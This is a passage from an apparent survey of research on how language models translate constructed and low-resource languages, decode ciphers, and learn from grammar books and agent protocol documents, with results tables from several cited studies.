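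Jeong and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B separately on eight of the languages. The table gives its chrF++ scores for translation into English, averaged where a column covers several languages. The training token counts cover only the translations the model learned to produce.

| Training tokens | Esperanto, Ido, Interlingua, Lingua Franca Nova | Quenya, Klingon | Lojban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1 | 14.6 | 19.0 |
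| 16,384 | 60.9 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| 131,072 | 63.8 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The four languages with recognisable vocabularies began 43 points ahead of Quenya and Klingon but finished only about one point ahead. Scores for Quenya and Klingon hardly rose over the first 16,000 tokens, then rose steeply. Kotava followed much the same curve until its smaller set of sentences ran out. Lojban also started slowly, even though its vocabulary is nominally borrowed. Familiar words therefore help a lot early on, but with enough sentence pairs a model can do nearly as well without them.

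### Familiar words and arbitrary symbols in a code

The same difference applies to codes that people or programs design. Suppose one warehouse system sends `deliver 40 crates friday` and another sends `k3 40 r7 d5` to mean the same thing. A model that has seen neither code can guess what the first message means, but not the second. With a complete key, the second need not be much harder, since models with an enciphered dictionary translated enciphered Manchu almost as well as ordinary Manchu.

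A guess based on familiar words can also be wrong without anyone noticing. In the first code, `friday` might be the day the crates leave or the day they must arrive, and only a description can settle it. With arbitrary symbols, a human reader can easily see that an entry is missing, but the low rate of abstention on damaged puzzles suggests that a model may still invent a meaning.

The choice of symbols can affect how well a model learns a language's rules, as well as its words. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) generated meaningless strings from two formal grammars and wrote each grammar's strings in three sets of symbols. They gave 18 open models sample strings, either in the prompt or as training data, and checked whether the models then assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Success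 depended on the choice of symbols when the samples were in the prompt, but not when the models were trained on them. The largest of these models had 13 billion parameters, and larger models were generally better at learning from the prompt, so the strongest current models may be less sensitive to the choice of symbols.

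## Deciphering ciphers with and without the key

A cipher disguises a message by changing or moving its letters according to a rule. The original message is the plaintext, the disguised version is the ciphertext, and the key is the setting the rule uses, such as how far to shift each letter. Ciphertext can look as foreign as Kotava, but the plaintext is usually in a language the model knows well. Anyone with the rule and the key can recover the plaintext exactly.

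The difficulty of deciphering a text depends on what the prompt contains. If the prompt contains the rule and the key, the model only has to apply them. If it contains a few pairs of ciphertext and plaintext, the model must first identify the cipher. If it contains only ciphertext, the model must break the cipher using only its knowledge of common ciphers and of the language of the plaintext.

### A shift cipher and a substitution cipher

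A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, give the example `FDW`, with a shift of 3. Moving each letter back three places gives 'cat'. Someone who had both `FDW` and 'cat' but didn't know the shift could work it out from one letter, because F comes three places after C. Someone with only `FDW` could try all 25 shifts, and 'cat' would be the only ordinary English word among the results.

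A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with an arbitrarily chosen one, so the key is a whole table. Here is part of such a key:

```
plaintext letter     b c d e g h i l o s t
ciphertext letter    L W B X K M F N Z R Q
```

With this key, `QMX BZKR LFQX QMX WMFNB` decodes to 'the dogs bite the child'. A solver with only this sentence pair could work out the eleven key entries it uses, but could not decode a new message containing a 'u'.

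A solver without the key or a sample might start with `QMX`, which occurs twice and is probably 'the'. Then `LFQX` ends in 'te', and the second letter of `WMFNB` is 'h'. If F stands for 'i', these words could be 'bite' and 'child', which would make B a 'd'. The remaining word, `BZKR`, could then be either 'dogs' or 'dons', because K appears nowhere else in the message.

### How much ciphertext a solver needs

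In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how to estimate the length at which a ciphertext is likely to have only one sensible reading. This length is the unicity distance:

U = H / D

H is the entropy of the key, the number of bits needed to specify it. D is the redundancy of the language, the number of bits per letter that its predictability saves.

A simple substitution cipher has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. If all letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits of information. Because English is predictable, a common estimate is only about 1.5 bits per letter, so the difference, D, is about 3.2. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives about 28 letters. The message about the dogs has 19, which is too few to expect only one reading.

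For a shift cipher, H is only 4.6 bits and the unicity distance is about one and a half letters. That distance is an average, so some longer messages are still ambiguous. For example, `ULYHU` decrypts to 'river' with a shift of 3 and to 'arena' with a shift of 20.

The unicity distance is the amount of ciphertext that contains enough information to determine the key, but it doesn't provide a method for finding the key. It also assumes that the solver knows the type of cipher, can test every key, and is looking for ordinary English. A list of names or part numbers is less predictable, so the solver needs more ciphertext to determine the key. If every possible plaintext were equally plausible, no amount of ciphertext would be enough.

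### Letters inside tokens

Ciphers work on single letters, but the tokens that language models read often contain several. The word 'the' is normally a single token, so a model must learn its spelling in training. Enciphering also breaks familiar words into unfamiliar fragments. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) found that their texts averaged 96 tokens in plain English and 238 after a shift cipher.

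A model that answers immediately has to work out the letters in each fragment, shift them, and regroup them into words without writing anything down. If it writes out each step, it can decode one letter at a time and then assemble the word from the written letters.

Prabhakar and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with seven-letter words and all 25 shifts. When GPT-4 answered directly, it decoded no words correctly for most of the shifts. When the prompt included an example decoded one letter per line, it averaged 32%. They also replaced the letters with numbers, which made decoding plain arithmetic, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect. It could therefore follow the procedure but had trouble moving through the alphabet.

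If errors were independent, an accuracy of about 85% per letter would be enough to produce that 32%. At the same accuracy, fewer than one 40-letter sentence in 500 would be entirely correct, so a model that gets most letters right can still fail on most full messages.

Tokens are only part of the explanation. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token, and it got 99.9% right. Morse code needs almost seven times as many tokens as plain English, far more than a shift cipher does. Yet in the tests by Maskey and colleagues, GPT-4o decoded 81% of Morse texts exactly, compared with only 12% of texts in Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and needs about 2.4 times as many tokens as plain English. Morse code is much more common on the web, so familiarity probably mattered more than the number of tokens.

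### Common shifts and probable sentences

Early experiments on shift ciphers measured how much familiarity with a cipher matters. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 which shift to use, showed it one sentence with its encoding, and asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each shift. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about 51% with a shift of 13. It got only 2% right with a shift of 2, and less than 3% with every other shift.

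A shift of 2 is no harder to apply than a shift of 3, but it is much rarer online. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1 or 3 (Julius Caesar used 3), and people on web forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Accuracy does not match frequency exactly, because 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that the researchers checked.

Accuracy also depended on the plaintext. With a shift of 13 in both cases, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences in which the researchers had replaced some words with unlikely ones and then shuffled the word order.

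Writing out the steps did not remove either effect. In the letter-by-letter test, Prabhakar and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% for nonsense strings such as 'xcbrouw' to 70% for common words such as 'mariner'. Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, then rose again for shifts from 20 to 25, where moving forward takes fewer steps than moving back. GPT-4 therefore seems to have actually carried out the steps, making more errors when there were more steps. The exception was a peak at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps even when each shift is done in its shorter direction, so familiarity must explain it.

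These effects were smaller in models trained to reason at length. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On ordinary sentences, the model did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but it did worse with 12 on less probable sentences. Its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable plaintexts to 92% on the most probable.

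### Fluent decodings that are wrong

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of probable plaintexts with Bayes' rule. The probability of a plaintext, given a ciphertext, is proportional to the product of two terms:

P(ciphertext | plaintext) × P(plaintext)

The first term measures how well the plaintext fits the ciphertext, and the second measures how likely the plaintext is as English. If a model handled the cipher perfectly, the first term would be 1 for the right plaintext and 0 for every other, so the second term would not affect the answer. When the model is unsure of the fit, the second term can decide the answer.

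Suppose a sentence about building a bridge ends with 'of their' and the enciphered word `bjy`, which a shift of 13 deciphers to 'owl'. A model might assign 'owl' a fit of 0.9 and 'own' a fit of only 0.05, but assign 'own' a probability a thousand times higher in that position. Multiplying the two terms then favours 'own' by about 56 to 1. The researchers don't claim that models actually calculate the two terms, but GPT-4 did write 'own' in this sentence. Across a set of similar sentences, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both wrote the expected word more often than the correct one.

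At rare shifts, GPT-4 made up whole sentences. With a shift of 12, 'Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning' became 'Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet'. Some outputs were famous quotations, and others contained words from the instructions. For example, a 'decision' influenced by the 'political climate' became a 'decryption' engineered by the 'programming language'.

A reader who sees only the output has no sign of the error, because the wrong sentence reads at least as well as the right one. Such errors are most likely where the message contains something unexpected, which may be the reason for sending it. Anyone who has the rule and the key can check a decoding by enciphering it again and comparing the result with the original ciphertext. 'Owl' gives `bjy` and 'own' gives `bja`, so the two ciphertexts won't match if the decoding is wrong. A translation from Kalamang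 can't be checked this way, because one meaning can have several correct wordings.

### Identifying a cipher from three samples

In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models three pairs of ciphertext and plaintext, then a new ciphertext to decode, without naming the cipher. The 262 plaintexts imitated private records containing names, dates and account details, and each appeared in nine ciphers. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the plaintext exactly.

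Rot13 shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. Polybius replaces each letter with its coordinates in a grid, and Vigenère uses a repeating keyword to vary the shift from letter to letter. Reverse and SwapPairs only rearrange characters. The researchers designed the last three ciphers in the table themselves. DualAvgCode replaces each letter with its two neighbours in the alphabet, ParityShift moves each letter one place forward or back depending on its numeric character code, and WordShift moves the first three characters of each word to the end of that word.

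The table gives the percentage of texts that three of the strongest models decoded correctly. The last column is from a second test in which the prompt also stated the rule.

| Cipher | 'Peter' becomes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot13 | Crgre | 83.2 | 59.9 | 73.3 | 88.4 |
| Atbash | Kvgvi | 75.2 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 86.5 |
| Polybius | 34 15 42 15 36 | 72.9 | 79.4 | 44.3 | 72.7 |
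| Vigenère | Pgeet | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reverse | reteP | 63.9 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 47.0 |
| SwapPairs | ePetr | 6.9 | 32.1 | 0.4 | 75.0 |
| DualAvgCode | OQdfsudfqs | 5.0 | 50.4 | 24.1 | 73.2 |
| ParityShift | Qduds | 58.2 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 74.4 |
| WordShift | erPet | 39.1 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| Average | | 45.14 | 40.59 | 25.91 | 57.72 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model with no special training to reason at length, had the best average without the rule, at 45.14. Otherwise, reasoning training usually helped. OpenAI's o1 scored 40.59 and the newer of two GPT-4o versions scored 6.40, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 25.91 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 9.86. But QwQ-32B-Preview, also a reasoning model, scored only 0.76.

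Many of Claude's wrong answers were close to correct. On ParityShift, its outputs were on average 98.8% similar to the plaintext, measured by how many single-character edits would correct them. The plaintexts average 134 characters, and a failed answer typically had about four wrong characters. Names accounted for 71% of Claude's errors on this cipher and 79% on Atbash. Names are hard to guess from context, so a decoding error in a name is less likely to be corrected by luck.

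Other errors came from guessing at the meaning. In one record, a police sergeant in the homicide department became a manager in finance. Models also left out or added characters, and sometimes rearranged a sentence into a form with labelled fields. Some outputs had almost nothing to do with the plaintext. Such outputs made up 44% of o1's errors on Rot13. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models sometimes overanalyse easy problems.

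Less predictable texts were harder here as well. Adding typing errors and odd punctuation to the 40 most predictable plaintexts lowered Claude's accuracy from 59.2% to 25.1%. In a separate set of texts with sensitive numbers, enciphering the digits as well as the letters lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 25.4%, though part of that drop may come from having to work out how the cipher treats digits.

Stating the rule more than doubled DeepSeek-R1's average, to 57.72, but raised Claude's by only 5.3 points. Adding a written description to samples can therefore help a great deal, at least for a model that works through the description step by step.

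The descriptions of two ciphers were faulty or incomplete. The prompt for WordShift wrongly stated that each word was enciphered with the Caesar cipher, another name for a shift cipher. WordShift actually leaves the letters unchanged and only moves them. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 8.4% to 1.5%, possibly because it relied more on the description than on the samples.

The prompt for Vigenère described the method but not the keyword. The printed samples fit the keyword ACL, but the position in the keyword also advances at spaces and punctuation marks, which the textbook version normally skips. A model that found the keyword but followed the usual convention would go wrong after the first word. This may explain some of the near-zero scores, but models have failed on Vigenère in other tests too.

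### Breaking a cipher from ciphertext alone

Maskey and colleagues gave six chat models 501 texts in each of nine ciphers and encodings, without samples or keys. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 98% of the texts in the shift cipher, 96% in Morse code and 92% in Atbash. For these three, the model only had to recognise a well-known system, because every shift-cipher text used the familiar shift of 3, and Morse code and Atbash have no key to find.

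Claude almost always failed when recognition was not enough. It decoded 1% of the Vigenère texts and none of the texts in a rail fence cipher, which arranges the letters in a zigzag over several rows and then joins the rows end to end.

The texts contained enough information for a solver to do better. A random nine-letter keyword, the length used for Vigenère, has an entropy of about 42 bits. In principle, about 13 letters of ciphertext are enough to determine such a key (the unicity distance), and many of the texts had around 300 characters. A rail fence cipher has fewer possible keys than the text has characters, so a simple program could try them all. The models apparently did not search for keys, or could not do so accurately.

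Adding one sample pair for each method to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 66% to 90% on the shift cipher, but only from 12% to 17% on Atbash. With the same samples, the small reasoning model o4-mini decoded 88% of the Atbash texts. Most of the models in these tests and in CipherBank date from 2024, so newer reasoning models may do considerably better, especially if they can write and run a program.

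The task becomes harder still when the language of the original text is also unknown. In *Rashid* (2026), a model received enciphered text in various languages, together with translated examples and word meanings. It had to name the language and the type of cipher, recover the original text and translate it. The model consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. In every language tested, the text it recovered scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, close to random. It often merely translated the supplied word meanings into the language it had guessed.

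The paper concludes that any success at translating these texts must come from learning the enciphered language as a new one. The same is probably true of enciphered Manchu and French, because models had a dictionary in the prompt and didn't need to recover the original spelling. A good translation of an enciphered message is therefore not evidence that the model has broken the cipher.

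## Training models and building tools to use a description

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a description in its original form and measured how well it translated. To get more out of the same material, researchers have also trained models to look things up, rewritten the rules, moved the document out of the prompt, or used an ordinary program to apply the grammar.

### Rewarding good translations

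Supervised fine-tuning gives a model a prompt and the correct translation, then adjusts the model's weights to make that translation more likely. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own translations, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues compared the two as ways to teach a model to use whatever dictionary entries and examples its prompt contains, in any language.

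Each prompt had a short profile of the language, the sentence to translate, two dictionary entries per word, and three or five similar sentence pairs. If a grammar was available, the prompt also included two excerpts from it. It ended with a request to reason step by step before translating. The training set had about 23,600 sentence pairs in 11 languages: four written varieties of Romansh, which the model translated into German, and seven languages with open grammar books, which it translated to and from English. GPT-5 mini wrote the dictionary entries for those seven, and no speaker checked them.

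The reward was the chrF score of the final translation, or zero if the output contained no identifiable translation. The reasoning was not scored. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write eight answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a translation that scores only 25 still counts as good if the other seven score 15. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

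The table gives chrF scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model. The new languages, which were not in the training set, are Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The model translated into them from English. "Without materials" means the prompt contained only the language profile and the instruction.

| Training | Romansh varieties from training, with materials | The same, without materials | Five new languages, with materials | The same, without materials |
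|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 21.5 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.2 | 46.4 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 30.5 | 26.8 | 11.9 |

Fine-tuning was better for Romansh, and most of its advantage remained without the materials, so the model had stored much of the language in its weights. In the new languages, the fine-tuned model did worse with the materials than without them. After reinforcement learning, the materials added 15 points, compared with 5 for the untrained model. Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, showed the same pattern, with 14.1 before training, 8.7 after fine-tuning and 23.9 after reinforcement learning.

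### What the trained model takes from the prompt

Without the materials in its prompt, the model trained by reinforcement learning was no better at the new languages than the untrained one, so its gain must come from those materials. Rewards during training support this. A run without the materials stopped improving after about 50 steps, at a reward of about 29, while the run with all the materials reached 68.

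Šnajdr and colleagues also gave the materials at test time to a model that had trained without them. It scored 28 when translating into Kalamang, compared with 25.6 for the untrained model and 34.6 for the model that had trained with the materials. So about a quarter of the improvement came from practice at translating and at giving the answer in the right form, and the rest from practice with the materials.

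The model mostly learned to use the dictionary and the sentence pairs. When the researchers left the grammar passages out of both training and testing, the Kalamang scores fell from 34.6 to 33.2 for translation into Kalamang and from 38.4 to 38.2 for translation into English. The score for translation into English fell by 9 points without the sentence pairs and by 7 without the dictionary. The prompts for the other four new languages apparently contained no grammar passages. The reward may partly explain why the model made little use of grammar, because a correct case marker raises chrF only slightly in a sentence of ordinary length. A reward based on exact match, or on the endings alone, might better train the model to use the rules.

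The comparison also makes fine-tuning look worse than it probably is. The fine-tuned model scored 1.3 on Kachin. Even an unrelated sentence in the same alphabet usually scores around 10, so many of the model's outputs were probably empty or cut short. It had also trained on translations alone, while the model trained by reinforcement learning could write out its reasoning. On Kalamang, where the fine-tuned model evidently did produce translations, it scored 28.6, which is 6 points below the reinforcement learning model and 3 points above the untrained one. The paper nevertheless says that fine-tuning did worse than no training on every new language.

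Two of the outputs show what a difference of this size can mean. For 'Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold', the fine-tuned model wrote 'Rustam wants to wash his hands', and the other model wrote 'Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold'. Only the second output includes both events, although it has the wrong tense and lacks the 'but'.

A larger model can still do better without this training, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did with the full set of Kalamang materials. None of these studies applied the same training to a large model, so it is unclear how much a model that already uses its prompt well would gain.

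### Rules rewritten as pseudocode

To use a grammar book, a model has to find the rule that a sentence needs and then apply it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Read it in Two Steps*, tested these steps separately for Zhuang, a language of southern China. They divided a grammar into individual rules and paired each with test sentences that depend on it. An experimenter can then give the model all the rules and see whether it picks the right one, or give it the right rule and see whether it translates correctly.

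Finding the rule turned out to be a main bottleneck. Models also had trouble with complex rules, as Pei and colleagues note in their account of the study. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote the rules as pseudocode, which looks like a computer program but is meant for a reader. The vowel rule in the small olympiad-style puzzle would look something like this:

```
past_tense(stem):
    if the vowel of the stem is "u":
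        return stem + "tu"
    if the vowel of the stem is "e":
        return stem + "ti"
```

A linguist might write only that the ending agrees with the stem vowel, while the pseudocode specifies what the rule applies to, what to check and what to write. Its name also makes it easier to find. Ravikumar and colleagues report that the rewritten rules improved both retrieval and translation, but that experts had to write them by hand.

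Retrieval can't be the whole problem, since hand-picked grammar passages did not help with Southern Quechua. Rewriting the rules automatically doesn't reliably solve it either. Ravikumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract rules from three grammar books and turn them into pseudocode, which gave 399 rules for Kalamang, 144 for Tuatschin and 519 for Mandan. With extracted rules in the prompt, Gemini scored 25.3 on chrF++ for Kalamang, about 2.5 points less than with sections of the book. For Tuatschin and Mandan, the rules lowered its scores by 0.8 and 0.7 points compared with no help. (The paper's text makes this claim about grammar in the prompt generally, but on chrF++ it holds only for the extracted rules.)

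Drops of less than a point may be chance, but the rules clearly didn't help in these two languages. The book sections had an advantage because they contained translated examples.

### Worked analyses as training material

Pei and colleagues gave models worked analyses of Xibe and Chintang sentences, which removed the retrieval step. A program generates these analyses from treebanks (collections of hand-annotated sentences). At each step, it describes the words, inserts any grammar rule that the annotation calls for, and states how the words combine. For *kelune famit sorab*, it would identify *kelune* as a plural noun, quote the rule about *-ne*, and then state that *kelune* is the subject of *sorab*.

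Including such an analysis in the prompt raised scores considerably in Chintang, but only treebank sentences have one. Pei and colleagues therefore used another model to supply the missing analyses and trained models to write the analyses themselves. The table gives chrF scores for Qwen3-8B translating into English. Every prompt contained dictionary entries, and all except those in the last row listed the relevant grammar rules separately.

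| Treatment | Chintang | Xibe |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.8 | 26.7 |
| Fine-tuned on translations only | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Fine-tuned on analyses and translations | 25.1 | 25.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 25.5 | 26.2 |
| No training, correct analysis in the prompt | 31.2 | 27.8 |

In Chintang, learning to write analyses improved translation less than half as much as having a correct analysis did. In Xibe, the trained models scored slightly below the untrained one. When another model rated the Chintang translations for meaning, they scored 28.7 after training on translations only, 26.4 after training to write analyses, and 45.6 when made with a correct analysis.

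Reinforcement learning added almost nothing here, although it had a large effect in the Kalamang test. Possible reasons for the difference are that the model had already been fine-tuned, it wrote only four answers per prompt, and the prompts contained no translated sentences to imitate. The reward covered the translation, the format and the meanings of intermediate phrases, but not whether the model had identified the subject or object correctly. Pei and colleagues suggest checking the predicted sentence structure against the treebank in future. That would make the reward more informative, but newly documented languages are unlikely to have a treebank.

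### Storing the book outside the prompt

Keeping a long description in a prompt takes a lot of memory. As a model reads, it stores a set of numbers for every token in a key-value cache and uses them when it writes. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, Llama 70B needs 84 GB for this cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues replace the description's cache with a much smaller one, called a Cartridge, which they train in advance without changing the model's weights.

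To train a Cartridge, Eyuboglu and colleagues cut the document into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens and had the model write questions and answers about each piece. They then adjusted the cache until the model, without seeing the piece, gave each possible next word nearly the same probability as it did with the piece in its prompt. Caches trained the obvious way, by having the model predict the document's text, could reproduce the document but were bad at answering questions about it.

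For Kalamang, using five kinds of instruction to start the questions, such as asking for a summary or a practical use, raised the chrF score from 24.1 to 32.0 compared with always using the same one. Matching the probabilities, rather than just predicting the words of the generated conversations, raised the score from 24.9 to 33.5. Across all the documents tested, Cartridges matched the quality of ordinary prompting with 38.6 times less memory. Training a Cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on eight H100 processors.

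One weakness is that each piece covers at most a few pages. If a grammar states a rule in one chapter and an exception in another, no generated question is based on both passages.

SIEVE, by Asawa and colleagues, trains the description into the model's weights. A model divides the document into separate facts and rules, and a second model picks sets of them that belong together. The first model then writes a question that requires those rules and answers it, given only the relevant ones. Training then teaches the model to give the same answer without being given any rules. A person needs to supply only the document and three sample questions.

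On Kalamang, this method scored 24.48 with 16,000 generated examples, while a Cartridge trained on the same number scored 19.10. The comparison may be unfair to Cartridges, since Eyuboglu and colleagues got scores above 30 with their own models and settings.

Asawa and colleagues also tested SIEVE on calculating the price of a shopping basket in a shop with 30 discount rules. This is a cleaner test of rule use than translation, because every answer is either right or wrong and no one could guess the rules. When the model wrote its training answers with all 30 rules in view, it got 30% of the prices right after training. When it wrote them with only the applicable rules in view, it got 36% right. Picking out the relevant rules therefore helps in producing training material as well as in answering questions.

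The method can't give a model an ability it lacks. Llama 3.1 8B got 4.5% of the prices right with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training. Since the model learns from its own answers, it will also learn any mistakes it makes while reading the description.

### Manufactured training sentences

Another way to turn a grammar book into training data is to make new sentence pairs from those in the book. From *kelu famit sorab* 'The dog bites the child', a program can replace *famit* with *gupo* to get *kelu gupo sorab* 'The dog bites the fish'. In a language with more endings, the new word may also need a different form, which the program can work out from the rules in the grammar.

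Ravikumar and colleagues extracted the sentences, words and rules from each book. For 400 sentences, a program picked a word to replace and looked up words with similar meanings in the dictionary. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote each new sentence using either the five most relevant rules or the matching sections of the book. The researchers varied the part of speech, the form of the grammar and the number of new sentences per original (5, 10, 15 or 20) to make 32 training sets for each language. They trained a copy of Gemini on each set and tested it without the book. The table gives chrF++ scores for translation into English.

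| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Book sections in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Training on the book's own sentence pairs | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Training on manufactured pairs, average of 32 sets | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Training on manufactured pairs, best of 32 sets | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

Training on the book's sentences worked better than prompting with the book for Tuatschin and Mandan, but far worse for Kalamang. Manufactured sentences beat the real ones in 75% of the training sets for Kalamang, 59% for Tuatschin and 16% for Mandan. The best scores are inflated because the researchers picked the best set by its results on the test sentences. Someone working on a new language would have to choose a set without those results.

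Adding more data sometimes made the models worse. With 20 new sentences per original, every Mandan model did worse than the one trained on real sentences, and the models began to write grammatical labels instead of translations. Some of the manufactured sentences were also ungrammatical. For example, some attached a suffix for verbs with an object to a verb that can't take an object. Errors like this are hard to catch when nobody on the project speaks the language.

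The low Kalamang scores may be due more to how Gemini was trained than to the manufactured sentences. Training on the book's real sentence pairs improved Gemini by only 1.4 points, whereas a small translation model that Aycock and colleagues trained on about 1,200 pairs scored 28.6. The test sentences differ, but that alone can't explain a gap of 16 points. Ravikumar and colleagues trained only a very small set of added weights to keep the model from memorising the data, which may have limited its learning too much. The manufactured sentences might be more useful for training a conventional translation model, which the researchers suggest but did not try.

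### A program for the grammar and a model for the wording

The methods above all use a language model to produce the foreign sentence or work out its meaning. *LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages* (Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues, 2024) uses an ordinary program for this instead. The paper presents a translator for Owens Valley Paiute, a critically endangered language of the western United States with almost no public texts.

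To translate into English, the user builds a Paiute sentence from menus. After each choice, the program removes the options that would break a rule, so the user can't combine an object with a verb that doesn't take one. Here is one sentence it can build:

```
wo'ada-ii        pagwi-noka    u-zawa-dü
mosquito-near    fish-far      it-cook-PRESENT
'This mosquito is cooking that fish.'
```

The endings *-ii* and *-noka* show that the mosquito is near the speaker and the fish is far away, and the prefix *u-* has to match *-noka*. The program passes this information to GPT-3.5 Turbo as a list in English: subject 'mosquito', near; object 'fish', far; verb 'cook', present. The model turns the list into an English sentence without receiving any Paiute.

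Of 100 randomly generated sentences, 98 had accurate translations. That result is much better than any Kalamang score, but the task was much easier. The program had built the sentences itself, so it already knew the structure and meaning of each one, and the model only had to word them in English. The program could not have translated a sentence from a Paiute story, because its vocabulary fits on one page and it handles only simple statements with a subject, a verb and sometimes an object. Some of the accurate translations still lost information. For example, 'the jackrabbit is eating the worm' omits that the jackrabbit is out of sight and the worm is nearby.

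In the other direction, the user can type any English sentence. The model breaks it into simple statements and drops whatever the program can't express, such as adjectives. The program then builds the Paiute sentences, and the system translates them back into English so the user can see what was lost.

When a word is missing from the vocabulary, the program keeps the English word and adds the Paiute ending. For 'Birds will migrate and return', it produced two sentences with Paiute words for the bird but English verbs. A learner can see immediately that the verbs are missing, but the automatic check rated the back-translation as 0.94 similar to the original, on a scale where unrelated sentences average 0.57, because the English verbs had passed through unchanged. When Coleman and colleagues blanked out the unknown words, the score fell to 0.78.

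### Using the methods on a new language

The methods differ greatly in the preparation they need before someone can translate with a newly published grammar and dictionary. They also differ in how easily someone can correct the description later.

| Method | Work before the first translation | Work after a correction to the description |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | None | Edit the prompt |
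| Model already trained to use such materials | Make the dictionary and sentence pairs searchable | Edit the entry |
| Pseudocode rules | Rewrite the rules, by hand for the best evidence so far | Rewrite the affected rules |
| Worked analyses | Annotate every sentence to be translated | Revise the affected analyses |
| Cartridge or SIEVE | Generate thousands of questions and train on them | Train again |
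| Manufactured sentences | Label about 200 lines of the book, generate sentences and train | Generate and train again |
| Rule-based program | An expert in the language writes the program | Change the program |

Reinforcement learning is the only kind of training here with good evidence of transfer to other languages, so a model can be trained once and then used on any later language. The trained models' absolute scores are still low, and most of the benefit depends on having a dictionary and example sentences as well as the grammar.

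Training a Cartridge makes most sense when many people will query the same long document. For translation alone, a short prompt of retrieved examples may save as much.

A rule-based program takes the most expert time to build, but it applies its rules consistently, and someone can trace an error to a particular rule or dictionary entry. An error in a trained model's weights is much harder to locate. The program's main disadvantage is that it rejects or simplifies anything its developers didn't foresee, and unforeseen input comes up constantly in a human language. This limitation should matter less for a protocol with a fixed set of message types, where a model could write the program from the protocol document.

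## How agents write down a protocol and whether other models implement it alike

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do, for instance which hotel room to book for its user. Two agents can write to each other in English, but then one model has to write every message and another has to read it, which is slow and expensive. For messages they exchange often, they can instead agree on a protocol, a fixed format with an agreed meaning, and have ordinary programs write and read the messages. They record the agreement in a text called a protocol document. As with a grammar book, someone who had no part in writing it may later have to work from it.

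### Agora and its protocol documents

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, a set of conventions for agents that run on different models and have different owners. Agora lets the agents choose the format of each message, mainly according to how often they need that kind of message. For very common jobs, such as retrieving bank data, they use an existing standard and code written by people. For less common jobs, they negotiate a protocol document, and their models write short programs, called routines, to handle the messages. They use plain English for rare requests and return to it when a routine fails.

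The two sides don't have to work the same way. An agent that sends hundreds of forecast requests may use a routine, while an agent that receives one a month may have its model read the request and write the answer in the agreed format.

One of the demonstrations has an agent that manages guided tours in London and must warn its user when heavy rain is likely on a booked date. It runs on Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model, and gets its forecasts from a weather agent that runs on GPT-4o. At first the tour agent asks in English. Later it proposes a protocol, the weather agent works out the details, and the tour agent accepts them. The final document has a name, a one-sentence description, a sample request with its reply, and definitions of five fields:

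| Field | Part of | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| `date` | Request | Date of the forecast, as YYYY-MM-DD |
| `location` | Request | Place of the forecast, as text |
| `temperature` | Reply | Predicted temperature for the day, in °C |
| `precipitation` | Reply | Predicted precipitation for the day, in mm |
| `weatherCondition` | Reply | "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy" |

In this format, a forecast of rain, 11 degrees and 12 mm of precipitation becomes `{"temperature": 11, "precipitation": 12, "weatherCondition": "rainy"}`.

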